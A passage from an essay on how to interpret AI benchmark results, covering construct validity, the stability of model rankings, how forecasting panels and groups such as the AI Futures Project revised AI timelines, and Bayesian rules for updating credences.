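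Convergent and discriminant tests show why size matters. Suppose two reasoning tests have a correlation of 0.90 across models, and each has a correlation of 0.82 with a test of factual recall. The first figure is good convergent evidence, but the second is poor discriminant evidence because it is almost as high. Now suppose that all three tests have a correlation of 0.9 with size. Among models of equal size, a correlation of r between two tests becomes:

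(r − 0.9²) / (1 − 0.9²)

This gives 0.47 for the two reasoning tests and 0.05 for reasoning and recall. The reasoning tests share something beyond size, which was not apparent from the original figures. If the original correlation between the reasoning tests had also been 0.82, we would have had little reason to think they measured anything that the recall test did not.

Epoch's capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. This is weak evidence that the index measures a particular ability, because almost any two measures of AI progress will correlate over a period in which models improved at nearly everything.

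Researchers can't tell whether a set of correlations supports the label "reasoning" unless they know how strongly reasoning should correlate with other abilities, such as memory or social skill. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that they should therefore begin with a theory of how abilities relate. A nomological network, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, is a web of such relations, and the term for an ability gets its meaning from the ability's place in the web.

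Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence or completing a syllogism make up broad abilities such as reasoning, and a general factor explains why the broad abilities correlate. Researchers would first design a benchmark for each task and check that it predicts scores on other benchmarks of the same task. They would then use a weighted average of the task scores as a reasoning score, and check that it rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

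If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the tests or the theory could be wrong, which is Duhem's problem again. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because their design is still immature. But he accepts that a theory of human abilities may need to change to fit language models, and that changing the theory changes what "reasoning" means. By Lakatos's standard, a revision made after an unwelcome score should therefore lead to a new prediction.

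A correct pattern of correlations would not settle the transfer claim, because it describes how scores vary between models, while the claim is about the method each model uses. Freiesleben answers a similar objection by saying that if a real ability causes the scores, it should also produce the right correlations. A mismatch would then be stronger evidence against the label than a match would be for it, because familiarity with similar problems from training could also produce a match.

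### Rankings and absolute scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but thinks they have been useful anyway. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that their main scientific contribution is to rank models, because rankings often carry over to new data when absolute scores do not. He cites CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures that ranks popular models much as ImageNet does. He also cites ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that differs from ImageNet in almost everything except size. When researchers trained the main image-recognition designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that critics and defenders of benchmarks can both be right because they want a score for different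 purposes.

Hardt does not think this stability extends to today's language models. Developers train them on different and often unknown data, so a worse model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar tasks. He proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test. If a model's lead disappeared after this training, it probably came from earlier practice.

Researchers now combine many tasks into one ranking, much as an election combines voters' preferences, and this creates another difficulty. Hardt warns that the more varied the tasks are, the more the ranking can shift because of irrelevant changes. In this invented example, models A and B attempt three tasks, and the model with the lowest average rank wins. Two weaker models, C and D, then join the ranking.

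| Task | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| **Average rank of A** | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| **Average rank of B** | 1.67 | 1.67 |

A is ahead at first, but B takes the lead when C and D join, although neither A nor B has changed. Epoch's index avoids this reversal because it uses scores instead of ranks. But new models can still change the estimated difficulties and slopes, and therefore the estimated capabilities of models already in the index.

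Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. But even a perfectly stable ranking would be limited evidence about reasoning, because one model would still come first if every model relied on resemblance to its training data. A ranking is evidence for or against the transfer claim only when that claim and the resemblance claim predict different orders, for example if a model with less practice on a kind of problem overtakes one with more when the problems become unfamiliar.

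## What forecasters did with the benchmark results

Several groups publish dated forecasts about AI and revise them as new benchmark scores come out. These revisions are a public record of how forecasters responded to the results, and between 2025 and 2026 they did not all move in the same direction.

### Panels that expected lower scores

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). In late 2025 it asked for predictions of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

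The problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set. A commenter also pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and if five such models tried independently, at least one would do so 22% of the time. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but by less than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

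The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on MATH, on the general-knowledge test MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-level olympiad result that came in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The result therefore favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of 3.7, although neither group expected it.

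In spring 2026, a benchmark result again nearly overtook a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Panellists have raised their long-term expectations slightly. On a scale of technological importance where credit cards rate 7 and the rise of humans rates 10, experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. A small change may be reasonable, because a programming score is weak evidence about how much AI will change society.

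The spring survey also included a question about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047. People often quote the 2050 date without the condition. With a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, its overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% around 2057.

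The question is about what panellists will agree on, which may differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised its first report on the panel after critics objected to how it presented a similarly framed question.

### Dates for automated coding and research

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The group first moved its forecasts later. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, also by the group, says that newspapers misreported this change. Some had compared the old model's most likely date with the new model's median.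 When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median, so this comparison exaggerates any delay.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Based on new models and METR's enlarged suite, both now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than the 5.5 they had previously assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six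 months. Kokotajlo would have to defend changing his criterion after an impressive result, just as a sceptic would have to defend the opposite change.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. It added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo became more confident because both gave nearly the same date as the method based on time horizons. But he had guessed the main inputs to all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, so the three results are far from independent. They also made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This moves the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown, even if their opinion of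 the technology hasn't changed.

The largest revision came in November, after METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated from an index of test scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI's own contribution accounted for about 80% of the current extra speed. It also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

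Five days after that report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, as the blogger Zvi records in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

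Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR is right, AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Under even their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. As with a surprising pass on a benchmark, the result may be real or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose that METR would report such a figure with probability 0.8 if the speed-up were real and 0.1 if it were not. (These probabilities, like all unsourced ones below, are illustrative.) A credence of 0.04 then rises to 0.25. To end above 0.5, a person must put the chance of a false report below about 0.03 or decide that the initial credence of 0.04 was too low.

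Lifland and colleagues mostly took the second course and looked for mistakes in their model. In one calculation, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate and got a median of February 2027. This treats the estimate as certain, whereas Jeffrey's rule would also give some weight to the futures that don't match it. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

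In the same month, Naam concluded the opposite. He reports that from June to October, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted.

### A median that moved later

Anthony (2020), a user of the public forecasting website Metaculus, asked when somebody would announce the first "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding conversation test, score 90% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

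The median forecast on Metaculus moved from October 2027, when fewer people had forecast, to April 2027 at the end of August 2025. It returned to October 2027 within two months and was August 2028 by July 2026. Forecasters on the site don't have to give reasons. Users can list "key factors", but the second most popular one in October 2025 was a joke about an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

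The passage of time is a better explanation for this than growing scepticism during a year of rapid progress. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the system would appear by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Interpolating between these dates puts about 36% of the probability before late July 2026. If nothing has qualified by then, removing that 36% moves the median to about the 68th percentile of the original forecast, which falls in 2029. The actual median was earlier than that, so forecasters had become slightly more optimistic than the passage of time alone would imply.

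The terms also matter because they require someone to put one system through this odd collection of tests, and a model might be able to pass them long before anyone runs them.

### Present credence and expected future credence

A person whose possible rises and falls in credence balance, as Bayes's rule requires, has a present credence equal to the average of their possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is:

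credence now = sum of (chance of each outcome × credence after it)

Suppose a reader has credence 0.2 in the transfer claim for next year's models. The reader also gives a 0.7 chance that one of these models will do well on a new test, and knows that a good result would raise the credence to 0.5. These numbers are inconsistent because the reader's current credence should equal the expected credence after the test. The good result alone contributes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to that expectation, so the current credence should already be at least 0.35.

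The rule also limits how often large changes can happen. Let p be a person's credence now and q the chance that it will ever double. Imagine that the person stops collecting evidence at the first moment the credence reaches 2p. Choosing when to stop cannot change the average, which is still p. The futures in which the credence doubles contribute at least q × 2p to that average, and the others cannot contribute less than zero. Therefore:

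p ≥ q × 2p, so q ≤ 1/2

By the same argument, the chance that a credence will ever rise tenfold is at most one in ten.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this limit to people who become much more worried about an AI catastrophe whenever a new model impresses them. If they expected the model to be impressive, most of the worry should have come earlier. He had made this mistake himself in 2021, when he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. These estimates imply a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived, but when he imagined facing it, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He could have noticed the inconsistency without new evidence by asking what he would believe in a future he already considered likely.

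People can still sometimes predict the direction of their next revision. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to read the result. They will almost certainly become more confident, but the small chance of a drop to zero balances the likely small rise. Usually people should expect to move towards what they already think is true, so a sceptic who keeps becoming less sceptical has reason to be suspicious.

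Carlsmith describes an exception. A boat is on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. A mile before the possible waterfall, the passengers will see a sign if there is no waterfall. They should expect to see no sign and become more worried, even though they will probably survive. But their estimate should rise only to 10%, and the missing sign could not justify a jump to 50%.

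Repeated revisions in one direction are a warning sign of bad reasoning, but they don't prove it. If someone's credence rises from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 40%, that rise had at most a one-in-eight chance by their own initial estimate. This can happen to people who reason well, and among the thousands with opinions about AI, those with the most dramatic reversals attract the most attention. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels made several errors in the same direction, but this doesn't prove bad reasoning either. All of the questions depended on the overall pace of AI progress, so one surprise about that pace could explain most of the errors.

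Frequent reversals can also be a sign of overreaction. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) that, for a Bayesian who starts with credence p, the squares of all later changes in credence should add up to no more than p(1 − p) on average. Starting from 0.5, the limit is 0.25. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, back to 0.8 and back to 0.5 has a total of 0.50, and has probably overreacted to some of the news.

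These rules apply to the probability of a fixed claim, such as that an event will happen before 2029, but not to a median date, which can predictably drift later, as the Metaculus question shows.

Mowshowitz applies Carlsmith's criticism to the people who changed their dates after METR's report. He asks what they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, and thinks they should have made a large part of the change months earlier. He may be right about some of them, but Lifland and colleagues had written down their expectation of less than 4%, so readers can see that the report surprised them. Carlsmith also warns against keeping an estimate low just to look consistent. He advises people whose old number was wrong to say "oops" and move to the right one.

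### When the same result moves people apart

Two people can see the same result and reasonably revise their beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a model correctly answers a very hard problem after almost no visible working. The quick answer suggests a powerful method if the problem is new, but memory if the problem has been online for years, because a model that worked out the solution would usually need longer.

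The two readers in the table accept the same likelihoods. If the transfer claim is true, a quick correct answer has a probability of 0.4 whether the problem is new or old. If the resemblance claim is true, the probability is 0.1 for a new problem and 0.8 for an old one. The readers disagree only about whether the problem was new.

| | Chance that the problem was new | Likelihood ratio for transfer | Credence before | Credence after |
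|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Second reader | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Neither forecaster has made a mistake, and finding out when the problem first appeared online would reduce their disagreement. In the earlier case of a doubtful test, a fault could only weaken an update, because it made the result uninformative. Here the auxiliary assumption determines which claim the result favours.

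People can also reach different conclusions because they trust a source to different degrees. After METR's estimate, a reader who put the chance of a false report at 0.1 would move from 0.04 to 0.25, as calculated above, while one who put it at 0.02 would move from 0.04 to 0.63. Outsiders cannot easily settle which reader is closer to the truth because METR withheld some of its evidence.

The gap between a median of 2050 and a forecast for 2027 is partly due to different definitions. Automating AI research is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every office job, and the earlier date assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. But definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

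People can also disagree about which results count. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, while the speed-up of AI researchers' work was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, a measure of real use, had since overtaken the prediction.

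### Biased reading of evidence

In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The experimenters swapped the results for half of the students, so each method supported deterrence as often as it counted against it.

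The students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. After reading both studies, supporters of the death penalty said they now favoured it more, and opponents said they now opposed it more.

The researchers measured this change by asking the students how their opinions had moved. Arthur Miller and colleagues found in 1993 that people report such polarisation much more often than before-and-after comparisons of their opinions show it.

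It can be rational to trust an unwelcome study less, just as it can be rational to trust a doubtful benchmark less. But if the two groups had agreed on how likely each result was under each hypothesis, the two studies together should have shifted both groups' beliefs in the same direction or not at all.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp examined this condition in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what influences what. Two Bayesians who agree on the likelihoods must revise their beliefs in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis. But when the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, they can rationally move apart, as the two readers of the quick answer did. In the researchers' experiment, people tended to revise their beliefs in the directions that the networks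 predicted.

The students' polarisation does not by itself prove that they were irrational. Supporters may have believed that most researchers opposed the death penalty and skewed their results to match, while opponents believed the reverse. But this defends a person's revision only if they held the belief about researchers before seeing the result and also apply it to results they like.

In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference to the bias. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result greatly reduced it. Someone who dismisses a benchmark after a high score can ask whether they would also have dismissed it after a low score from the same harness and problems.

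### Public bets

People who bet on a forecast have to state their criteria in advance, and a loss is hard to reinterpret. In January 2023, ChatGPT got a D on a midterm exam by the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would earn A's on five out of six of his exams by 30 January 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. It then got another on a newer midterm, which made memorised answers an unlikely explanation. Caplan said that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades, but conceded that "GPT-4 is the wolf". He was now almost certain to lose the bet, though it had almost six years left.

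In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their probabilities that an AI would be capable of winning gold at the IMO by 2025. Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. They bet for credit instead of money, and Christiano wrote that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one bit, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of his view of AI progress. With probabilities of 8% and 16%, a failure would have given Christiano a ratio of only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. AI systems achieved gold-level results in July 2025, which favoured Yudkowsky's view.

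Christiano had also said beforehand that a gold would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to about 40%. By the expected-credence rule, the absence of a gold should then have lowered it to about 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% is 25%. He has since moved much further than one olympiad would justify. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and was calling for a pause.

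A bet on broader abilities is still open. At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. If a panel of judges finds that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. These stakes favour Brundage only if he puts the chance of success above 20,000 / 22,000, or 91%. Marcus could accept them even if he thought he would probably lose, so the bet is stronger evidence of Brundage's confidence in AI than of Marcus's doubts.

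Neither man has yet had to concede. Some of the tasks look much closer than they did in 2024, such as learning almost any new video game within hours or translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. But three of the ten require a Pulitzer-caliber book, an Oscar-caliber screenplay and a Nobel-caliber discovery, all with little or no human help. Brundage can lose only two tasks, so he needs at least one of those three, and whether he gets it may depend on the judges' taste.
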